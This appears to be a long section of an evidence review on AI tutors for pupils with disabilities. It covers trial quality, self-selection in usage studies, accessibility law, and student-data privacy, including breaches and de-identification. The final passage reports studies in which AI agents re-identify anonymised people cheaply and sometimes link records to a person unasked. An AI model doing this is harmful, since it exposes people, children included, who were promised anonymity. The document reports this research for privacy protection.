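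Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 165 Chinese kindergarten children with ADHD to three groups, which all had two half-hour sessions a week for eight weeks. A chatbot taught the first group to hear and manipulate the sounds in words, taught the second group the same skill with added rhythm exercises, and gave the third group storybook activities. The first two groups did better than the storybook group on tests of this skill. The rhythm group also read about seven more characters, out of a possible 120, than the first group.

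The trial is good evidence for the rhythm exercises. It does not show whether a chatbot teaches such children better or worse than a person, because all three groups had the chatbot. An adult was present throughout to work the device and bring children's attention back to the task, but was not allowed to explain anything or give hints. The analysis covers the 146 children who finished.

Mitsea and colleagues describe another randomised trial, by Dong and colleagues (2025), in which reading books with a ChatGPT-4 chatbot improved language and reading in kindergarten children with ADHD. Many of the other ADHD trials in their review tested games or brain-signal devices that train attention. Better scores on an attention test don't show that a child has learned more maths or reading.

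### Autism

The best controlled study of an AI tutor for autistic people tested Noora, a Stanford University chatbot that teaches conversation rather than a school subject. Noora presents a remark, such as a complaint about a stressful job. The user judges whether it is positive, negative or neutral, then replies, and Noora gives feedback on whether the reply was supportive. According to Stanford University's *AI social coach offers support to people with autism* (2025), the remarks come from a pool of 330 that the researchers wrote or checked, so the LLM generates only the feedback during practice.

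*Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 30 people aged 11 to 35. Half practised with the chatbot Noora for about four weeks, and the others waited. Each participant had a 20-minute video conversation with a person before and after this period, and independent raters scored both. The share of suitably empathetic replies rose from 17 to 51 percent in the Noora group and hardly changed in the waiting group.

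Testing people in a real conversation is much better than testing them in the app. But the conversations included the same kind of emotional remark that participants had practised with Noora, and nobody tested whether the improvement lasted. Participants also had to be able to hold a 20-minute conversation, so the trial provides no evidence about autistic people who speak little or not at all.

A follow-up study had only three participants, all young adults on a hospital internship. They started using Noora at different times so that the researchers could check whether each one improved only after starting, and all three did. The third made most of his progress once he could dictate his replies instead of typing them, so the way he gave answers seems to have mattered as much as the teaching.

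Other claims about autism are weaker. Atturu et al. (2025) call an AI therapy platform effective because children's developmental age rose by 45 percent and their social age by 52 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, and children would have developed during the 48-week programme anyway. The developmental quotient, which adjusts for age, rose by 11 percent (p = 0.19).

### Blindness, deafness, speech and motor impairments

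The case for AI tutors for pupils with sensory, speech or physical disabilities rests mainly on what the technology could do. A tutor could describe a graph to a blind pupil, give a deaf pupil written explanations, accept typed input from a pupil with a speech impairment, or accept spoken input from a pupil who can't use a keyboard. Most of these features give pupils access to the tutor, but access doesn't necessarily mean they learn more from it.

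None of the 16 studies in Park and colleagues' review concerns blindness, deafness or speech impairment. Relevant trials may still exist, because the example search terms in the review include "impairment" but not "blind" or "deaf". Mitsea and colleagues covered only neurodevelopmental and cognitive conditions.

Little of the evidence on motor impairments is about tutoring. Park and colleagues include a study in which 12 university students with motor disabilities learned backstroke with an AI swimming simulation and videos, while 10 others formed a comparison group. Mitsea and colleagues include a randomised trial of AI-supported occupational therapy to improve handwriting in children at risk of a coordination disorder. Neither study shows whether pupils who can't hold a pen or use a keyboard would learn a school subject such as algebra from an AI tutor.

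### An average effect of 1.26 SD

Park and colleagues report that AI programmes for students with disabilities have an average effect of 1.26 SD, about four times the average for human tutoring. This figure is implausibly large. Only one of the 16 studies was randomised, and ten failed the design standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government body that rates education research. Four had no comparison group, so any progress the children would have made anyway was counted as an effect of AI.

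The breakdown by disability is even less reliable. The largest effect, 1.92 SD for ADHD, comes from a single study of six boys with no comparison group.

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Based Interventions for Students with Learning Disabilities*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence "unanimously positive" but preliminary. Unanimous results from small studies are a concern, because a few should find no effect by chance even if the tools work. Researchers may be leaving disappointing results unpublished. Park and colleagues found no statistical sign of this in their own set of 16 studies, but such tests often miss it with so few studies.

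Mitsea and colleagues' review looks stronger because it includes only randomised trials. However, Park and colleagues do not count one of these trials as randomised. That trial involved 70 boys with mild intellectual disabilities who used educational apps in Saudi Arabia. The reading effects in the randomised trials are also implausibly large. As a share of explained variation, they range from 0.48 to 0.81, which in a simple comparison of two groups would mean gains of roughly two to four standard deviations. Tests that closely match the exercises could explain part of this.

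A third review, *AI-based educational interventions for enhancing cognitive learning* (2026), reports gains of 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations in attention, memory and managing mental load. Robots produced some of the larger gains, so these averages are a poor guide to the effects of tutoring software.

### How an AI tutor can shut a student out

Reviews of effectiveness provide little information about accessibility failures. Mitsea and colleagues excluded studies that reported only usability or technical performance, and Park and colleagues list no error rates among their outcomes. The ways software fails disabled users are well understood, but these reviews give no figures for how often AI tutors fail in those ways.

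A chat window can be useless to a blind pupil even if the tutor's replies are excellent. A screen reader, which speaks the text on a page, announces a new message only if the developer has marked that part of the page as one that updates. Otherwise the pupil sends a question and hears no reply. A screen reader also cannot read an equation displayed as a picture without a text description. With some settings it may skip a hyphen used as a minus sign, so that −3x = 12 is read as "3x equals 12", which changes the solution from −4 to 4.

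Speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with people who stammer, have slurred speech or are deaf, because developers train it mostly on typical speech. If a tutoring system transcribes a right answer incorrectly, it marks it wrong, lowers its estimate of the pupil's skill and sets more exercises on something they already know. Pupils are much better protected if they can check and correct the transcript before sending it.

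Simplifying a word problem can change the question. Removing "at most" from "A bus holds at most 40 pupils", for example, means the sentence no longer states an inequality. Shortening sentences can also remove the words that explain how two quantities are related. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Research and Development Partnerships Using AI to Support Students with Disabilities* describes a project that uses ChatGPT and human experts to rewrite word problems in MATHia, an intelligent tutoring system, and tests the new versions in quick randomised trials. This is a sensible way to find out whether a simpler problem still teaches the same mathematics.

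A tutor may also make wrong assumptions if it is given a pupil's diagnosis. Two autistic pupils can need opposite things, and an LLM given only the diagnosis may talk down to one of them or avoid figures of speech that the pupil understands. Park and colleagues argue, but do not measure, that algorithms may miss the context of a disability. Telling the tutor what helps, such as "one instruction at a time", is usually safer and avoids sending a sensitive health record to the company.

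A related question is whose standards a tutor like Noora should teach. Dolan notes that the neurodiversity movement regards autistic ways of communicating as valid, and that Noora is for people who have asked for help with social expectations. A school that assigned such a program to every autistic pupil would be teaching those expectations to pupils who may not have asked for help.

### What accessibility law requires

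In the United States, a 2024 federal rule under the Americans with Disabilities Act sets the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1, level AA, as the technical standard for the websites and apps of state and local bodies, including public schools. THE Journal's *Deadline Extended for ADA Title II Compliance* (2026) lists student portals, mobile apps and learning management system content among the things the rule covers. The rule also applies to services provided through third parties, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Extends Public Entities’ Compliance Deadline for ADA-Related Website Accessibility*, so it covers an AI tutoring system that a public school buys from a company.

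The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives public bodies serving 50,000 people or more until April 26, 2027 to comply, a year later than before. Smaller bodies and special district governments have until April 26, 2028. A school district's deadline depends on the population of its city or county rather than its enrolment, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. The department extended the deadlines after education groups and others said that compliance was difficult.

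The Department of Justice is considering a separate rule that could change the requirements for schools, according to *DOJ Delays Website Accessibility Compliance for 1 Year* (2026), a notice from AASA, the American school superintendents' association. Regardless of the new deadlines, schools still have a general duty not to discriminate against disabled students.

Meeting the standard would fix only some of the failures above. Level AA requires text alternatives for pictures, full use by keyboard, and status messages that a screen reader can announce. It sets no limit on speech recognition errors, so a tutor that complies can still repeatedly misrecognise what a pupil says. It also does not require simple language, since WCAG puts reading level in its stricter AAA tier.

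European Union law is less direct. The Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 covers the websites and apps of public bodies, but member states may exempt those of schools and nurseries, except for essential administrative functions such as enrolment. The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to listed products and services, including e-books, smartphones and online shopping, but it does not list teaching software as a separate category. A school's duties when it uses an AI tutor therefore depend heavily on national law.

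### An AI tutor in place of a specialist teacher

A school short of money or staff may be tempted to offer an AI tutor instead of a specialist teacher, but pupils could learn much less as a result. Education Research Report's *Special Education Substantially Improves Learning* (2026) summarises a study of pupils in Massachusetts, Indiana and Connecticut, whose scores typically fell before they entered special education and rose sharply afterwards. Within three years, their scores were 0.2 to 0.4 SD above what their earlier trends implied. Some recovery after a decline is normal, but the gains held up under conservative assumptions.

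There is no comparable evidence for AI tutors used without specialists. Even the small average gain from Khanmigo came in sessions led by a teacher or intervention specialist. If pupils in special education are less likely to use a tutor, as they were in the reading trials, a school that replaces a specialist with software could leave some of them with no help.

One counterargument is that many students have no specialist for a chatbot to replace. Lynn Koegel, who leads the work on Noora, told Dolan that many autistic people get poor services or none, and that face-to-face help can be very expensive. Koegel has an interest in Noora's success, but her point is fair. The Noora trial compared using the chatbot with waiting, which is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get no help, but it doesn't support cancelling anyone's sessions with a therapist.

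Park and colleagues conclude that AI is more effective when it supports teachers than when it replaces them. This may well be true, but their studies do not test it. Mitsea and colleagues acknowledge that few of their trials compared AI alone with AI plus a person. One of their trials, by Miao and colleagues (2026), compared reading sessions led by AI with sessions led by social workers for children with ADHD, but it studied emotional regulation, not reading. *The Neglected 15%* reports positive effects for students with disabilities when human tutors work alongside AI software.

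In the United States, federal law requires schools to provide the services written into each eligible child's individual education plan, and buying an AI tutor does not remove that duty. A school could reasonably offer an AI tutor to a child who is waiting for an assessment or between weekly sessions with a specialist, if someone checks that the child can and does use it. The greater risk is that this temporary measure becomes permanent because the tutor is cheap and makes the waiting list look shorter.

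## Studies without random assignment, and what reviews of the research conclude

Randomised trials made up about 8 percent of the 818 papers on AI in education that the SCALE Initiative had collected by October 2025. Comparing students who used a tool often with students who hardly used it is easier than running a trial, because the platform already has the records. However, these comparisons can show a large gain even when the tool has no effect.

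### A useless tutor with keen users

Suppose a school gives 100 pupils an AI tutor that has no effect. Half the pupils are keen on maths and average 80 on the exam, and the other half average 60. Keen pupils are also more likely to use the tutor:

| | Keen pupils | Other pupils | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tutor often | 40 | 10 | 76 |
| Rarely use it | 10 | 40 | 64 |

Frequent users score 12 points higher than other students. If the standard deviation is 10 points within each half of the school, it is about 14 points across the whole school, so the gap is 0.85 standard deviations. Researchers call this self-selection.

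Researchers usually try to correct for this by comparing pupils who had similar scores beforehand, but this removes only part of the problem. Suppose an earlier test puts 80 percent of the keen pupils in the top half of the class and 80 percent of the others in the bottom half. In the top half, frequent users still average 79 and the rest 70, and the gap in the bottom half is also nine points. The gap would disappear completely only if the earlier test identified every keen pupil.

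### The 5 percent problem

Companies that sell practice software often report gains only for students who used it as recommended. Laurence Holt collects several examples in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024). In a Khan Academy study of 99 school districts, students who used the software for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week gained 0.26 SD, but only 4.7 percent of students did so. Evaluations of DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL found gains of 0.14 to 0.22 SD for students who followed the recommendations, and Holt says the share who did was similarly low.

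If the practice caused the whole 0.26 SD gain and the other students gained nothing, the average gain across all students would be 0.26 × 0.047, or about 0.01 SD. The true figure could be lower, because students who reliably practise for 30 minutes a week might have done just as well with a workbook.

Teachers and schools also influence how much students use a program. Holt cites a Harvard study of DreamBox in which their practices mattered more to usage than students' preferences did. Frequent users may therefore have better-organised teachers, who would raise scores with or without the software.

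American purchasing rules do little to discourage this kind of evidence. Schools that spend federal Title I money on a program need evidence that it worked for at least 300 students, but Holt points out that the rules set no minimum share of the student body. At Khan Academy's rate of 4.7 percent, a company could find 300 suitable students among about 6,400 who had access.

### An optional textbook at Dartmouth

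The same problem affects a study of Phosphor, an online statistics textbook with quizzes, which students at Dartmouth College used in spring 2026. An LLM marked the written answers, and students could retake the quizzes as often as they liked. The textbook was optional and ungraded, and about 90 percent of the students on the course tried at least one quiz.

Bard's *Balancing Efficacy and Engagement in Interactive Texts* (2026) estimates that students who completed all 24 lessons and all three review quizzes would score 1.30 SD higher on the final exam than students who completed none. Adjusting for a midterm score reduces the gap to 0.71 SD. Bard treats 0.71 SD as a lower bound because Phosphor may already have raised the midterm scores, in which case the adjustment would remove some of its benefit.

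That may be true, but the adjustment leaves some of the self-selection in place, as in the invented school. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the real effect could be well below 0.71 SD, or zero. The estimate is also imprecise. After the adjustment, neither lessons nor reviews have a statistically significant link with exam scores. Only 20 of the 138 students in the analysis had completed no lessons. They scored 3.9 points lower than the rest, out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance.

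Bard's best argument against self-selection is that the link between completed lessons and exam scores changed when the quizzes did. In the first part of the course, the quizzes included written answers, and each completed lesson was associated with about 1.6 extra points on the midterm. In the second part, the quizzes were all multiple-choice, and the link disappeared among students who had completed at least one lesson. If the first result arose only because keener students completed more lessons, the link should have appeared in the second part too.

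But completing a multiple-choice quiz with unlimited retries takes less effort and understanding than completing a written one, so it is a weaker sign of a good student. Quiz completion rose from 50 to 59 percent when the written questions were removed. The topics also changed, and Bard introduced the review quizzes at the same time. Assigning the two kinds of quiz at random, as Bard proposes, would settle the question.

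Phosphor also had a chat assistant, but it received only 72 questions all term, so conversation with an AI tutor can have contributed little to any effect the textbook had.

### Schools that used Coursemojo and schools that did not

Comparing whole schools avoids part of the problem, because a school's average includes the pupils who ignore the tool. *Coursemojo Efficacy Study* (Schechter, Gulemetova and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to evaluate an AI assistant for English lessons. Coursemojo asks pupils questions about the text the class is reading and gives feedback on their answers and writing. The researchers compared six Tennessee schools that used it in grade 6 with six that did not, and adjusted for pupils' earlier reading scores and backgrounds. In a second study with the same title, they compared two Texas schools with 11 others.

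| | Tennessee | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with and without Coursemojo | 6 and 6 | 2 and 11 |
| Effect on state test | 0.12 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Effect on a second reading test | 0.10 SD (Aimsweb) | No significant difference (MAP) |

These effects are believable and about the size that the Khanmigo trial found. But in Tennessee, the Coursemojo pupils started 0.11 SD behind the others, and 40 percent of them came from poor families, compared with 25 percent of the others, so the result relies heavily on the statistical adjustment. The Texas result depends on two schools, where one good head of English could make as much difference as the software.

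The Texas brief also omits the null MAP result for pupils as a whole, which appears in the review by Walker and colleagues. It reports MAP results only for pupils in special education, among whom the 69 Coursemojo users scored 0.36 SD higher. Yet the brief concludes that Coursemojo pupils "consistently outperformed their peers" on both MAP and the state test.

Its headline figure, a rise in the pass rate from 60 to 70 percent, is hard to reconcile with the small rise in scores. If every pupil's score rose by 0.07 SD, the pass rate would rise by only about three percentage points. Teachers may have concentrated on pupils close to the pass mark, or the adjustment may have worked badly.

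Both reports also compare frequent and infrequent users. In Texas, pupils who used Coursemojo in more than 12 weeks of the year scored 67 points higher than those who used it in fewer, although the program's estimated effect was only 10.5 points. The two groups were nearly equal in size, so if use caused the gap, the infrequent users would have scored about 23 points below pupils who never had Coursemojo. It is much more likely that pupils who were weaker or often absent used it less. Schechter and colleagues nevertheless suggest in the Tennessee report that occasional use may be counterproductive, and recommend at least 2.5 days a week.

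LXD Research ran both studies and also certified them as "moderate" evidence under federal standards. So schools should probably read that label as a description of the study design rather than an independent judgment of the product.

Chance affects comparisons of single classes even more. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes an economics course in which one section of 29 students was encouraged to use AI and another was not. The AI section was more engaged but scored no higher. With so few students, the comparison could easily have missed a gain of nearly half a standard deviation, even if the two sections were otherwise identical.

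### Problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of maths problem rather than comparing AI users with non-users. The problems came from ALEKS, a practice platform with more than four million students a year and no generative AI of its own. Students can paste its word problems into ChatGPT in seconds, but its graph problems are much harder to copy because students must read a plot and move points on the screen. If students became lazier or the platform became faster after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the change should affect both kinds of problem.

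The researchers used 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, but did not change detectably in grade 5, where children have less freedom to use a chatbot. On a college placement test from the same company, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised. These results are strong evidence that many students were using AI to get through their practice.

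The evidence that they learned less is weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers on the supervised placement test, not from the 3.2 million practice records. The odds of a right answer on a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, with a confidence interval from 2 to 44 percent. If students had previously got 60 percent right, a 25 percent fall in the odds would lower that to about 53 percent.

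On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain a fall under supervision together with a rise without it. But the two changes could have different causes. If students were getting worse at word problems for some other reason, such as weaker reading after the pandemic, supervised scores would fall, while cheating could still push unsupervised scores up. Students probably did use AI during unsupervised tests, but the rise on those tests does not establish why supervised scores fell.

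AI could also have caused the damage by distorting placement test results. Students usually take a first placement test unsupervised, practise on the platform, then take a second test. A student who uses ChatGPT on the first test may get credit for skills they lack, and the platform may then give them too little practice in those skills.

The researchers acknowledge that they could not observe AI use or follow the same students from practice to test. Four of the five work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Their finding is still consistent with the Turkish trial, in which students who practised with plain GPT-4 did worse on exams. Like that result, it is a reason for caution about chatbots that give students answers, but it does not show how a tutor designed to teach would affect learning.

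### How Stanford got from 1,686 papers to 52

The November 2026 review by Walker and colleagues is the most useful summary of research on generative AI in schools because it is selective. It updates the SCALE Initiative's March review, which found strong evidence of cause and effect in 20 of 818 papers. Walker and colleagues went through 868 newer papers, published between October 2025 and June 2026, of which 201 were randomised trials or had a carefully chosen comparison group.

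An LLM, Gemini 3.0 Flash, read 185 of the 201 papers and scored each from 1 to 3 on eight points, such as whether the groups were similar at the start and whether the outcome measure was reliable. A score of 1 on any point ruled a paper out, and 81 passed. Stanford researchers read those 81 and the 16 papers the LLM had not screened, and kept 32. Adding the 20 from March gives 52, of which 42 concern tools for students.

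Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students when they use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use helps consistently. They also find that students often enjoy AI tools without learning more from them. For example, Taneja and colleagues (2026) had 124 people study cell division. Participants found two AI chat tools easier and more engaging than a searchable textbook, but those who used the better AI tool did not score significantly higher than those who used the textbook.

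These conclusions are sensible, but the word "consistently" needs care because the review lists results instead of averaging them, and many of the studies are small. A trial of 50 German student teachers found no significant difference in learning between a chatbot and Excel, but with 25 people in each group, the trial could have missed an effect of half a standard deviation. Some of the apparent disagreement between studies may therefore be due to chance.

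The review also draws mainly on preprints from one online archive, so it may miss work published elsewhere. Most of the new studies took place in universities. Only a few tested students again after a delay, usually of about a week, and the researchers say the evidence does not show whether AI tools produce lasting gains. In their October 2026 review of LLM tutors, Adak and colleagues likewise found little evidence from delayed tests and little on whether students can apply what they learned to new problems.

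The review's total of 52 includes little evidence from American schools. The March version had no studies of students in American schools, and the November update added five. Three of these, the two Coursemojo evaluations and the ALEKS study, did not use random assignment. The other two are the NUMI experiment, which covered one lesson, and a study of a neuroscience lesson with 58 students. The Khanmigo trial and the trials at Maryland and 19 other universities appeared in August, after the review's June cutoff.

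### Why averages of ChatGPT studies are so large

Meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, tend to be much more positive. Several have reported large average gains from ChatGPT. Weidlich and colleagues (2025) argue that these averages provide little evidence about learning, for two main reasons.

One problem with these meta-analyses is that they combine scores on work students did with ChatGPT's help and scores on tests they took without it. In the Turkish trial, for example, plain GPT-4 greatly improved practice scores but lowered exam scores, so whether a meta-analysis records a benefit or harm depends on which scores it uses. If five studies measured assisted work and found gains of 1.0 SD, and five others used unassisted tests and found no gain, the average would be 0.5 SD, which describes neither set of results.

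The other reason is that many studies do not make clear what ChatGPT was compared with. The comparison students may have had a good teacher, a textbook or nothing, and the ChatGPT group may also have had extra exercises or more time. An average across such studies has no definite meaning because each study measures a different effect.

Restricting the evidence to unassisted tests removes the first problem, but the results still vary widely. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) converts results from such tests into standard deviations. In one trial, students who had ChatGPT scored 0.40 SD higher on an orthopaedics exam. In another, guided use of AI raised scores by 0.86 SD and unguided use by 0.09 SD. A third found no significant effect from either guided access (−0.12 SD) or unrestricted access (0.04 SD). A school choosing an AI tutor would learn more from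 the trial most like what it plans to do than from the average of all three.

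## Student data: what AI tutors collect and how it can be protected

A school that chooses an AI tutor also has to decide who may keep and read what its pupils type. A 12-year-old stuck on −3x = 12 might write to an LLM tutor, "i got 4, couldnt do the rest bc mums back in hospital and i ran out of adhd meds". An older tutor without a chat window would have recorded a wrong answer and the time it took, but the LLM tutor's records also include the child's diagnosis and a parent's illness, linked to a school account.

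### Where the message goes

The pupil's device sends the message to the tutoring company, which adds its own instructions and usually the conversation so far. The company sends all of this to the model provider, such as OpenAI or Google, and the reply comes back the same way. Contracts and settings differ, so the table describes a typical arrangement.

| Place | What it typically holds | Who can read it | What could go wrong |
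|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's device | An open chat, a saved login | Anyone who uses the device, and the school if it runs monitoring software | A classmate opens the chat |
| Tutoring company | Messages, replies, name or account number, school, sometimes a profile | Engineers and support staff | An attacker uses a stolen password, or someone leaves a database open |
| Model provider | The text it receives, often for a limited time to check for misuse | Staff who review flagged messages | The provider keeps the text longer than the school expects |
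| Logs and backups | Extra copies for fixing faults and measuring use | Engineers, sometimes outside analytics firms | Copies remain after the company deletes the chat |
| Teacher dashboard | Full chats or summaries | Teachers and administrators | Staff who don't teach the pupil read about the family |
| Training data | Chats chosen to improve a model | Developers and people who label text | The model repeats a detail, which is hard to remove once training is over |

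The tutor resends the conversation to the model provider with every message, so if the student asks ten more questions in the same chat, the provider receives the remark about the hospital eleven times. If the company also saves the remark in a profile, the provider may receive it with every new chat for years. Some companies scan chats for signs that a child is in danger, which gives more people a reason to read them.

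Records of clicks and answers are much easier to make anonymous than tutoring conversations. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, point out that such records mostly contain no personal details, whereas conversations can include names, ages, places and schools. Pupils can also reveal something about their health or family without being asked, in an excuse, a joke or a request for more time.

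An AI tutor can also store what it infers about a pupil. *Your AI Tutoring Vendor Is Building a Psych Profile of Every Student*, from CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, warns that tutoring systems build a psychological portrait from hesitations, mistakes and abandoned problems. A platform could do this with its records, but the warning probably overstates what most LLM tutors do now, since few keep even a running estimate of what the pupil knows.

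### What has gone wrong

The large school data breaches of recent years hit ordinary record systems, not AI tutors. In December 2024, an attacker used stolen login details to copy the records of millions of current and former students from PowerSchool's student information systems, the databases in which schools keep enrolment, contact and other records. The BC Freedom of Information and Privacy Association's *School boards caught unprepared in mass student data breach* puts the number of Canadians affected at about 5.2 million. The data included medical information and social security numbers, according to Global News' *Federal probe into massive PowerSchool data breach is being discontinued*.

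PowerSchool paid a ransom, but the attacker then also demanded money from school boards. The Toronto board told parents in May 2025 that the stolen data still existed, according to CFJC Today's *Federal privacy watchdog discontinues investigation into student data breach*. The privacy commissioners of Ontario and Alberta also faulted schools, some of which lacked adequate privacy and security arrangements with PowerSchool, as the law firm Deeth Williams Wall explains in *Privacy commissioners release findings from PowerSchool breach investigation*.

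The spring 2026 breach of Canvas, an online course system owned by Instructure, is closer to what could happen to an AI tutor, because the attackers took messages. Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026) lists usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment details and messages among the data involved, and reports that the attackers got in through free teacher accounts. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the group responsible claimed to have data on 275 million people at nearly 9,000 schools.

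Instructure's chief executive assures customers in *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) that "core learning data", such as coursework, was safe, but private messages may matter more for privacy. Instructure also announced an agreement with the attacker and said it had received digital confirmation that the data no longer existed, but after what happened in Toronto, schools have little reason to rely on that confirmation.

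The best-known failure that did involve AI was Ed, a chatbot that Los Angeles schools unveiled in March 2024. The start-up AllHere built it under a contract worth up to $6 million over five years. Within months AllHere had run out of money and furloughed most of its staff, and the district had switched Ed off, as Education Week (2024) reported. A whistleblower had also raised concerns that the chatbot was leaking student data, according to Gizmodo's *Another Forbes 30 Under 30 CEO Is Indicted for Fraud*. Prosecutors later charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors, but the charges do not concern pupils' privacy.

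AllHere filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy that August, according to Law360's *AI School Tech Founder Stole $10M From Investors, DOJ Says*. In Chapter 7, a trustee sells the company's assets, which can include data. A school's contract should therefore require the vendor to return or delete pupils' records if it closes, as well as when the contract ends normally.

Chatbot logs have leaked as well. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes an open database belonging to Chat & Ask AI, a general chatbot app that passes users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the messages were requests for help with suicide. Many AI tutors are built the same way, with a smaller company between the user and the model provider, and the provider's security does not protect the copies that the smaller company keeps.

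AI can also cause a breach by writing faulty code. A blog post by BeatMask, which is weak evidence, describes an education app whose AI-written login code let strangers in and blocked real users, exposing 4,538 student accounts. None of these incidents appears to have exposed conversations between pupils and an AI tutor, but LLM tutors are still new, and the Canvas and Chat & Ask AI cases show that school messages and chatbot logs can leak.

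### Collecting less and deleting sooner

Nobody has run trials of most privacy measures, so the evidence for them comes mainly from incidents like these. After the Canvas breach, Instructure warned that student ID numbers could be among the stolen data. St. Edward's University had chosen not to share those numbers with Canvas, according to its *Canvas Security Incident May2026 FAQ* (2026), so the attackers could not get them there. Names, email addresses and messages were still at risk.

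An AI tutor can teach algebra to "pupil 4831" without knowing the pupil's name, while the school keeps the list that links numbers to names. This works best with accounts that the school manages, separate from pupils' personal ones, so that homework questions are not stored with a child's search and video history. Federal Student Aid advises schools to remove unmanaged free accounts and to require a second proof of identity at login. A numbered account offers less protection once a pupil types identifying details, such as "its maya from mr shaws class".

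Deleting data sooner limits how many people a breach can affect. If a tutor gains 1,000 new pupils a year and keeps each pupil's chats for ten years, a breach could eventually expose the chats of 10,000 people. If it kept them for one year, the figure would be about 1,000. In October 2026, California warned of a breach at Educational Testing Service, which runs the state's school tests. The stolen records include disability types and cover some students who left California schools as long ago as 2006 (Greig, 2026, *California warns all public school students of data stolen in contractor breach*).

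American regulators now order companies to delete data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against Illuminate Education, a seller of grading and attendance software, after a 2021 breach exposed the data of 10.1 million students. The FTC alleged that the company had stored student data in plain text and waited nearly two years to tell some districts about the breach. The final order, from June 2026, requires Illuminate to delete data it does not need and to limit what it collects and how long it keeps data. *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (EPIC, 2026) reports that the FTC strengthened these terms after EPIC, a privacy group, asked it to.

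A promise not to train models on pupils' messages removes one risk, but the company may still store the messages and lose them in a breach. Models retain facts about people in their training data. In *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), three models without web access identified 15 to 28 percent of the people behind anonymised interviews, apparently from memory. Those people had public web pages, so a model is much less likely to retain one remark from one child's chat. Schools still have good reason to insist on the promise, because nobody can reliably remove a remark from a trained model.

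Running the model on the school's own computers keeps messages away from both outside companies. This has become more practical. Gemma 4 31B, a model that anyone can download, was the cheapest tutor in the GRE experiment by Northcutt and colleagues, and there was no clear sign that it taught worse than the others. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a model of that size on a single powerful laptop in *Redact or Keep?*, although a whole school would need much more computing power. The school would also have to secure its own server, which a small district may do less well than a large company.

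### How many names the software misses

De-identification matters most when a company or university wants to reuse conversations for research or training. Zhang and colleagues tested several programs on 200 maths tutoring transcripts from two platforms. People had marked the personal details in these transcripts by hand, and the table gives the share of those details that each program missed.

| Program | Platform with short question sessions | Platform with long lessons |
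|---|---|---|
| Two-stage system with Gemma, run locally | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 61% |
| Microsoft Presidio, standard settings | 18% | 9% |

In the local two-stage system, small programs first flag anything that might be a name, phone number or other identifier. Gemma then uses the context to classify each flagged item, such as whether "Riemann" is the pupil or the mathematician. Gemini had to find every identifier in a whole transcript at once. Unlike Gemini, the two-stage system was trained on transcripts from these platforms, so it might miss more elsewhere. On a separate set of transcripts chosen for their confusing names, Gemini missed none on one platform and 6 percent on the other, so its 61 percent result is not a fixed limit of the model.

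Even a 2 percent miss rate leaves many transcripts with a name in them. The long lessons each contained about 14 messages with personal details. If the program has an independent 2.3 percent chance of missing each detail, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.977¹⁴, or about 28 percent. The true risk may be higher, because the test counted a name as found even if the program marked only part of it. *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (2026) reports the same 2.3 percent for its own software, but apparently on the same 100 transcripts, so it adds little independent evidence.

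Presidio, a tool in everyday use, can do worse at removing personal details. Zhou and colleagues examined 1,000 sessions that a tutoring platform had already cleaned with it and found 201 messages that still contained personal details, including 159 names. In examples they modelled on its mistakes, Presidio catches "hey Olivia" but misses "hey olivia", and children often skip capital letters. It also removes too much. About 65 percent of the messages it had altered contained nothing personal, and it had mistaken the 180 in "180/pi" for a course number.

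Companies can reduce the damage from missed names by replacing the names they find with invented ones instead of blanks. A reader then cannot easily tell whether "Olivia" is real or invented. However, the miss rates above mostly cover names, and a program that found every name would probably still leave in the sentence about the mother in hospital.

### Identifying a pupil without a name

Re-identification means working out who wrote a text after someone has removed the names. Suppose a district of 50,000 pupils has about 2,000 girls aged 12. If one child in 300 has diabetes, about seven of these girls have it. If only one of the seven has recently moved from Poland, a transcript that mentions her age, sex, diabetes and move identifies her. Stolen records make it easier to match a transcript to a child. The California data, for example, includes each child's school, year, country of origin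 and type of disability.

AI has made it cheap to identify people from data stripped of direct identifiers. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of a technology forum who had linked to their professional profiles, removed the direct identifiers and asked an AI agent with web search to name them. It correctly named 67 percent, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. The agent also appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that an AI had conducted. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes link records to a person even when nobody has asked them to.

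Removing names and places does not stop an AI agent from tracing an interview to the person interviewed. Wen and Li took a sample of interviews that at least one AI had already traced and masked the names of people, places and organisations. For 85 percent of them, at least one AI still succeeded. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy by half. But false facts could spoil a transcript for research on teaching if they changed what the tutor was responding to.

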